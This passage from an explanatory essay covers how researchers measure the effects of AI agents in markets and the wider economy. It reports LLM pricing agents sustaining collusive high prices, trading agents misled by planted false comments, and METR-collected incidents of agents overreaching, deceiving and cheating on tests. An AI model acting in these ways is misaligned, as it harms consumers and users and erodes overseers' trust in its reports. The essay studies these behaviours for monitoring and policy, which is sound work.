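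A sensitive rule will often stop a market for no good reason. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates an hour of trading in one asset, with a safeguard that freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. If price changes followed a bell curve, the freeze would trigger by chance in about 0.135% of minutes, or roughly once every two trading days. Across 500 stocks, that is more than 250 false alarms a day, and real prices make large moves more often than a bell curve implies. The simulation also has a looser rule, modelled on one that American stock markets adopted after 2010. The price can't move more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

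The booking agents could have a circuit breaker too. A reservation service might refuse further cancellations for ten minutes if agents cancel 20% of the evening's tables within one minute. This would catch a sudden rush of cancellations at six o'clock, but not a slow change like the one in German fuel margins, where no single day's prices looked alarming.

### Language models that set prices

The German software had to learn from experience, and the margins took about a year to respond. Agents built on language models can reach high prices much sooner. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention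 of cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Firm 1's sales in each round were

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and each unit costs 1 to supply. Customers prefer the cheaper product, but some stay loyal to the other. From this formula one can work out what each firm earns per round:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit |
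|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, as a monopolist owning both firms would | 34 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 | 41 |

A firm that cuts its price earns 7 more for one round. If its rival then returns to the competitive price for good, the firm earns 12 less in every later round. Keeping the high price is therefore worthwhile if the firm values each round's profit at least about 40% as much as the previous round's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) starts from the general version of this result, that sellers can sustain high prices without an agreement only if they are patient enough.

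Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The other just repeated the importance of profit, and it led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A company could choose the second wording innocently. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

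The researchers also tested why the agents kept prices high. They went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. The agent set substantially higher prices than it did without the new sentence, so the notes do affect behaviour. However, the agents rarely brought up price wars themselves, mentioning them in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

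How a firm connects the model to the market may matter as much as the wording. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and prices should fall almost to cost. They first tested seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, and 25 of these had settled at competitive prices after ten million rounds.

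Two language model agents setting prices for competing firms could keep prices high when each saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when each agent instead saw a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose the probabilities from which software drew its prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

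Most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, but real rivals will differ. Those differences might bring high prices down, but Bichler and colleagues found a case in which prices stayed well above cost. One agent kept returning to a high price, and a differently designed agent learned to charge a little less. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) extends this work to four firms whose agents run on different providers' models.

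None of these experiments shows that shoppers are paying more. The simulated sellers face no new competitors and no customers who learn to wait for a discount. But the experiments do make it less reassuring that the effect in the German case was slow.

### Language models that trade

The main worry about trading agents is that they will make the same mistake at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the leftover responses agreed across models. As in the earlier example of 10,000 agents with correlated errors, adding more agents can't average out what they share. The researchers estimated that the variance of the average leftover response can't fall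 below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so any number of these models would provide at most about as much diversification as two independent ones.

More capable models agreed with each other more, but models from the same company did not agree significantly more than models from different companies. If that holds up, requiring banks to use several suppliers would help less than hoped. The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only seven models. These form 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them.

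Agreement can be useful. In a simulated market where the true value jumped twice in 100 rounds, prices followed it more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Every agent then saw eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

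This experiment was close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous and constant, and they told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the error may reflect obedience more than poor judgement. Real markets also include traders who profit by betting against a crowd. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can produce opposite results when tested with accurate information and with shared false information.

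### What financial authorities watch

Regulators have started paying attention to this kind of correlation. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report on the danger that financial institutions using similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The report was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority survey firms about their use of AI. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, has encouraged national authorities to monitor AI adoption and firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

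Knowing from a survey that forty banks use the same model isn't enough to predict whether all forty would sell on the same morning. Ross and colleagues therefore call for audits of how whole populations of models behave together. Central banks already test whether banks could survive a hypothetical recession. A similar test for trading agents could feed every firm's agents the same false report in a simulated market and count how many sell. Firms would have to submit the agents they actually use, with the instructions they give them, because the pricing experiments suggest that changing either could alter the result.

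### Why markets are easier to measure

Research on both cases depended on records that few other fields have. Each price or trade had a timestamp, and investigators could link it to a station or an account. Within each case, effects were measured in one unit, such as cents per litre or index points, so researchers could add up the effects of thousands of decisions. They could then compare the result with a baseline, such as the wholesale price of fuel or the price of the same futures contract half an hour earlier.

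Ross and colleagues describe a harder case, in which hospitals use agents to write insurance claims and insurers use agents to reject them. Both sides keep records in dollars, but nobody records what the correct bill would have been, so a rise in claims could come from better paperwork, sicker patients or agents exploiting the rules. Similarly, restaurant reservation systems don't record the diners who gave up looking for a table.

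Publishing good records can also change the market they describe. Germany required stations to publish their prices so that drivers could find cheap fuel. Clark and Ershov point out that the same data let pricing software monitor every rival continuously, which makes it easier to punish a price cut. The policy that let researchers detect the rise in margins may also have helped cause it.

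## Measuring agents across a whole economy

Outside the fuel and futures markets, only much rougher statistics are available for judging whether agents are making a whole economy less predictable. The most direct test would be to apply one simple, fixed forecasting rule every month and track its errors. Suppose the rule's forecasts of how full restaurants will be on Friday used to miss by 5 percentage points everywhere. A year later, they miss by 8 points in cities where agents make many of the bookings and by 6 points in cities where they make few. Dining has become harder to predict in both groups of cities, and agents may be responsible for the 2-point difference between them.

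No statistical office appears to publish such a series. To build one, an office would need to know where agents are making decisions, and existing figures on AI use don't show that.

### Counting firms, workers and actions

The best-known American figure comes from a survey of businesses that the government runs every two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17–20% of firms used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three of them in late 2025:

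| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

The Census figure gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a company with 200,000 employees. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees account for more than half of all workers and use AI the most. Allen thinks the gap is mainly due to such differences in what the surveys count.

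Weighting by employment probably explains less of the gap between the two surveys than Allen suggests. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32%, up from 18% but still far below the 78% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen also suggests that the executives who answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty may feel pressure to report that they use AI, while people answering the Census may leave out trivial uses.

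None of these figures measures how many agents are in use. A firm whose accountant asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet and a firm whose agents place all its orders would both report using AI. Asking firms whether they are scaling up agents would help, but it would still measure how many companies are doing so, not how many decisions their agents make. Mixing surveys can also create false trends. Brookings cites a comparison in which the Census put adoption at about 9% and the consultancy McKinsey put it at 72%, so combining one year's figure from each could show an eightfold rise that never happened.

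Developers' logs give a closer view of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studies the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, made through Anthropic's API.

Half of Claude Code's turns (the stretches of work before it stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though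 experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person. The second figure is reassuring only for single actions. If every job took 100 tool calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs would include at least one irreversible step. Nobody can calculate the real share from this sample, because Anthropic can't reliably link its API customers' calls into sessions. It also can't always distinguish real actions from tests.

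The study doesn't report how often agents deal with each other, although Anthropic's definition of an agent's actions includes sending messages to other agents. The study gives restaurant reservations as an example of small, well-defined tasks with little autonomy. That may fairly describe the diner's agent, but its log won't necessarily record whether a person or another company's agent answered for the restaurant.

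A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Like the first, it describes one company's product, used mostly for programming.

### Harm without a denominator

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI and combines reports of the same event into one entry. According to the security blog RockCyber, the 2026 AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. A rise like that can occur while agents become safer, because the count has no denominator. Suppose use quadruples while incidents double:

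| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by agents | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |

The rate of harm has halved, but the number of people harmed has doubled. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs the rate, while a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total.

Tasks may also be the wrong denominator for incidents that happen when agents interact. Four times as many agents can form about 16 times as many pairs, so these incidents could rise much faster than use.

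We can learn very little from dividing the incident count by the Census figures, because the incident database covers the whole world, many of its entries concern scams by individuals, and a firm that goes from one agent to a thousand still counts as one adopter. AI use among American firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 and incidents grew by 55% over roughly the same period, so incidents per adopting firm appear to have fallen by about 7.5%.

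The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses a different denominator, the total amount of AI news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the monitor's website, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But this share depends on what else journalists are writing about, so a wave of stories about new data centres would lower it even if no agent had become safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing attention, which is a more suitable use of such data.

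Editors' choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous roundup. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Other entries describe events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

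Every entry also has the same weight. A scam that used an AI-generated picture of a lost puppy to cheat a couple in Florida counts as much as software that allegedly helped petrol stations across California coordinate higher prices. Eleven entries come under agents and cybersecurity, but that group also includes cases of people using AI to attack others.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concentrates on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR collected 44 incidents for it in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their origins:

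| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's 21 incidents may reflect how much it publishes, since a company that disclosed nothing would add no incidents to that part of the list. METR chose its own 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. It also acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. The list is good evidence that agents sometimes overreach and deceive, since 25 cases involve both, but it can't show how often they do.

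Some harm is never recorded as an incident. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises the problem of harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual can detect it. For example, a driver who pays two cents more per litre for fuel has no incident to report.

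### No economy without agents

Even a perfect record of incidents wouldn't show what would have happened without agents. The German fuel study could compare towns where every station had pricing software with towns where none did, because people mostly buy fuel locally. In other markets, agents also affect businesses that don't use them. If agents reserve tables and later drop them, and diners respond by making more backup bookings themselves, a restaurant that only takes bookings by phone will get more no-shows too. Comparing it with one that accepts bookings from agents could then show no difference, even though agents had made both harder to manage.

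Industry statistics have the same weakness. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares early adopters' reasons for using AI with later output and productivity data. According to TechInformed, the reasons did not consistently match what happened in the adopters' industries. AI may not have delivered what the adopters wanted, or its effect may have been too small to see in industry-wide figures.

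A company that controls access to a market can measure the effect of agents better by running an experiment. A reservation service could admit agents in 20 randomly chosen cities and keep them out of 20 others for six months, then compare its forecast errors in the two groups. Diners rarely travel to another city for a meal, so the two groups would affect each other very little.

### Measuring how agents affect one another

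Darius and colleagues' imagined electricity grid includes trading agents that follow the herd and sellers that keep prices high without an agreement. Scenarios like these suggest what to look for, but they need statistics that can be tracked over time. Three would be especially useful:

| Statistic | Why it matters | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exchanges with an agent on both sides | Shows how much agents depend on other agents' behaviour | No figure for a whole economy |
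| Correlation between agents' decisions | Shows whether their errors cancel out | Laboratory tests, such as Ross and colleagues' study of seven models |
| Time to recover after a disturbance | Can show that a tipping point is near | Single events, such as the futures market's 23-minute recovery in 2010 |

The share of exchanges that are between agents can grow much faster than agent use, like the share of two-station markets where both stations had pricing software. If agents went from acting for 10% of diners and 10% of restaurants to 40% of each, and the two sides met at random, use measured by a survey would rise fourfold, while the share of exchanges between agents would rise sixteenfold, from 1% to 16%.

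Correlation is easier to measure than it sounds, because the daily total of errors contains information about it. If N agents each do one task a day and make a mistake with probability p, the average correlation between their errors is

ρ = [V / (Np(1 − p)) − 1] / (N − 1)

where V is the variance of the daily number of errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with a 10% error rate, the variance was about 90,000, from which the formula recovers the correlation of 0.01. A reservation service could calculate this without revealing anything about individual customers. It would have to allow for events such as storms and football matches, which can cause many errors on the same day even if the agents run on different models.

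Recovery time is useful because populations often recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point. In De Marzo and colleagues' equation for conforming agents, small disturbances fade at a rate of

r = 1 − β(1 − m²)

per round in which each agent chooses once on average. Here β is conformity and m is the split at which the population has settled. The rate reaches zero at the point where that settled state disappears. Take the booking agents with β = 2 that are stuck on service B although they lean towards A. When their bias towards A is 0.2, r is about 0.52. When it is 0.26, just short of the critical value of 0.27, r is about 0.18, so a small disturbance takes nearly three times as long to fade.

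An operator could look for this slowdown without knowing β or the agents' bias. But the slowdown would give no warning of a sudden outside shock, such as a false report that reaches every agent at once. Detecting it also requires many small, similar disturbances, and the flash crash provides only one recovery time.

### Identifiers, logs and investigations

A business can count exchanges between agents only if it knows when it is dealing with an agent. An agent identifier is a label that an agent sends with its requests to show that it is an agent and perhaps who is responsible for it. Rao and colleagues describe one proposal that builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. With such a label, a restaurant's system could recognise a diner's agent and record the booking as an exchange between agents. If the label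 also named the underlying model, the restaurant could check whether agents on the same model tend to cancel bookings at the same time.

Agent identifiers are not yet standardised, and people with something to hide have little reason to use them. A count based on identifiers would therefore give a minimum number of agents. It could still show a trend if the share of agents with identifiers stayed roughly constant.

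Working out who influenced whom requires activity logs. Rao and colleagues report that these logs are often scattered across systems, and that communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. A futures exchange avoids much of this problem because every order passes through it. But a booking that involves a diner's agent, a reservation service and a restaurant's agent may leave three partial logs with inconsistent timestamps.

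Incident reporting also lacks common rules. Each public database has its own criteria, and one participant in NIST's workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". The law only partly fills this gap. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A similar duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, does not yet apply in practice.

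The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These laws should improve the record of severe events. But they don't require companies to report how many tasks their agents complete, so a regulator couldn't calculate an incident rate. They also wouldn't cover thousands of small losses caused by agents that were each working as intended.

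Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. But it mainly lists problems, and workshop participants repeatedly asked for practical guidance. It deliberately leaves out adoption and broader economic trends, so a company could follow up every gap it lists without learning how its agents affect the market around them.

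METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Such investigations would help explain individual failures, but they can't replace routine counts because they only cover cases that somebody has already noticed.

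### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Logs of agents' work can reveal a lot about the people using them. The law may bar a company from sharing these logs without consent, and removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. A company can instead publish only totals, as Anthropic did in its autonomy study by grouping similar actions and dropping groups that contained too few actions or customers. Totals lose rare behaviour first, though, which is what an incident monitor most needs to find. Anthropic's researchers also couldn't read the underlying records to check the model's classifications. It might be better for companies to publish totals and keep the logs for a limited time, so that investigators could examine them after a serious incident.

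Workshop participants also worried about the cost of comprehensive monitoring, particularly for agents that work on long tasks. Common behaviour can be measured with a small sample. If agents make ten million tool calls a day and 1% are irreversible, a random sample of 10,000 would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. But the sample would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million calls, so a company would still need cheap automatic alarms on all its traffic.

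Companies may also want to protect details of their models and avoid giving evidence to people who might sue them. Statistical agencies have dealt with similar concerns for decades by collecting confidential answers from firms and publishing only totals. METR's two anonymous incidents suggest that some AI companies will share embarrassing information if they aren't named. But customers can't avoid a faulty agent if they don't know which one it is. A regulator could receive the names in confidence and publish them only when customers needed to act.

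### Forecasts that can be scored

The Census survey can also be used to test forecasts, because firms report whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. Highfill and Samuels found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. According to TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

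The later forecast was also more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been about 18%. In 2023, a forecast of no change would have been only slightly less accurate than the firms' own forecast.

Firms' expectations can add up to an accurate total even when many firms mispredict their own behaviour. For example, 20 firms in 100 might expect to use AI and 21 might end up using it, with only 15 firms in both groups. Five firms would have expected to use AI but not done so, and six would have used it without expecting to, but the total would be off by only one because these errors almost cancel out.

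The wording of the question also has to stay fixed. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5% to about 12%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted in the summer that use would change little would have appeared badly wrong. OpenAI froze its graders to avoid the same problem.

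Forecasts of incidents caused by agents don't appear to have a comparable record, and the AI Incident Database would be a poor basis for one. If the underlying rate stayed at 11 agent and cybersecurity entries per quarter, chance alone would usually produce between 5 and 18. The count can also change when editors decide to search one country's press.

A better forecast would use a company's own logs and a measure with a fixed definition, such as the number of times per million tasks that an agent deletes something without permission. The forecaster should predict the number of tasks separately. For example, a forecast of five incidents per million tasks and 20 million tasks implies 100 incidents. If the rate is right but agents complete 40 million tasks, there will be 200.
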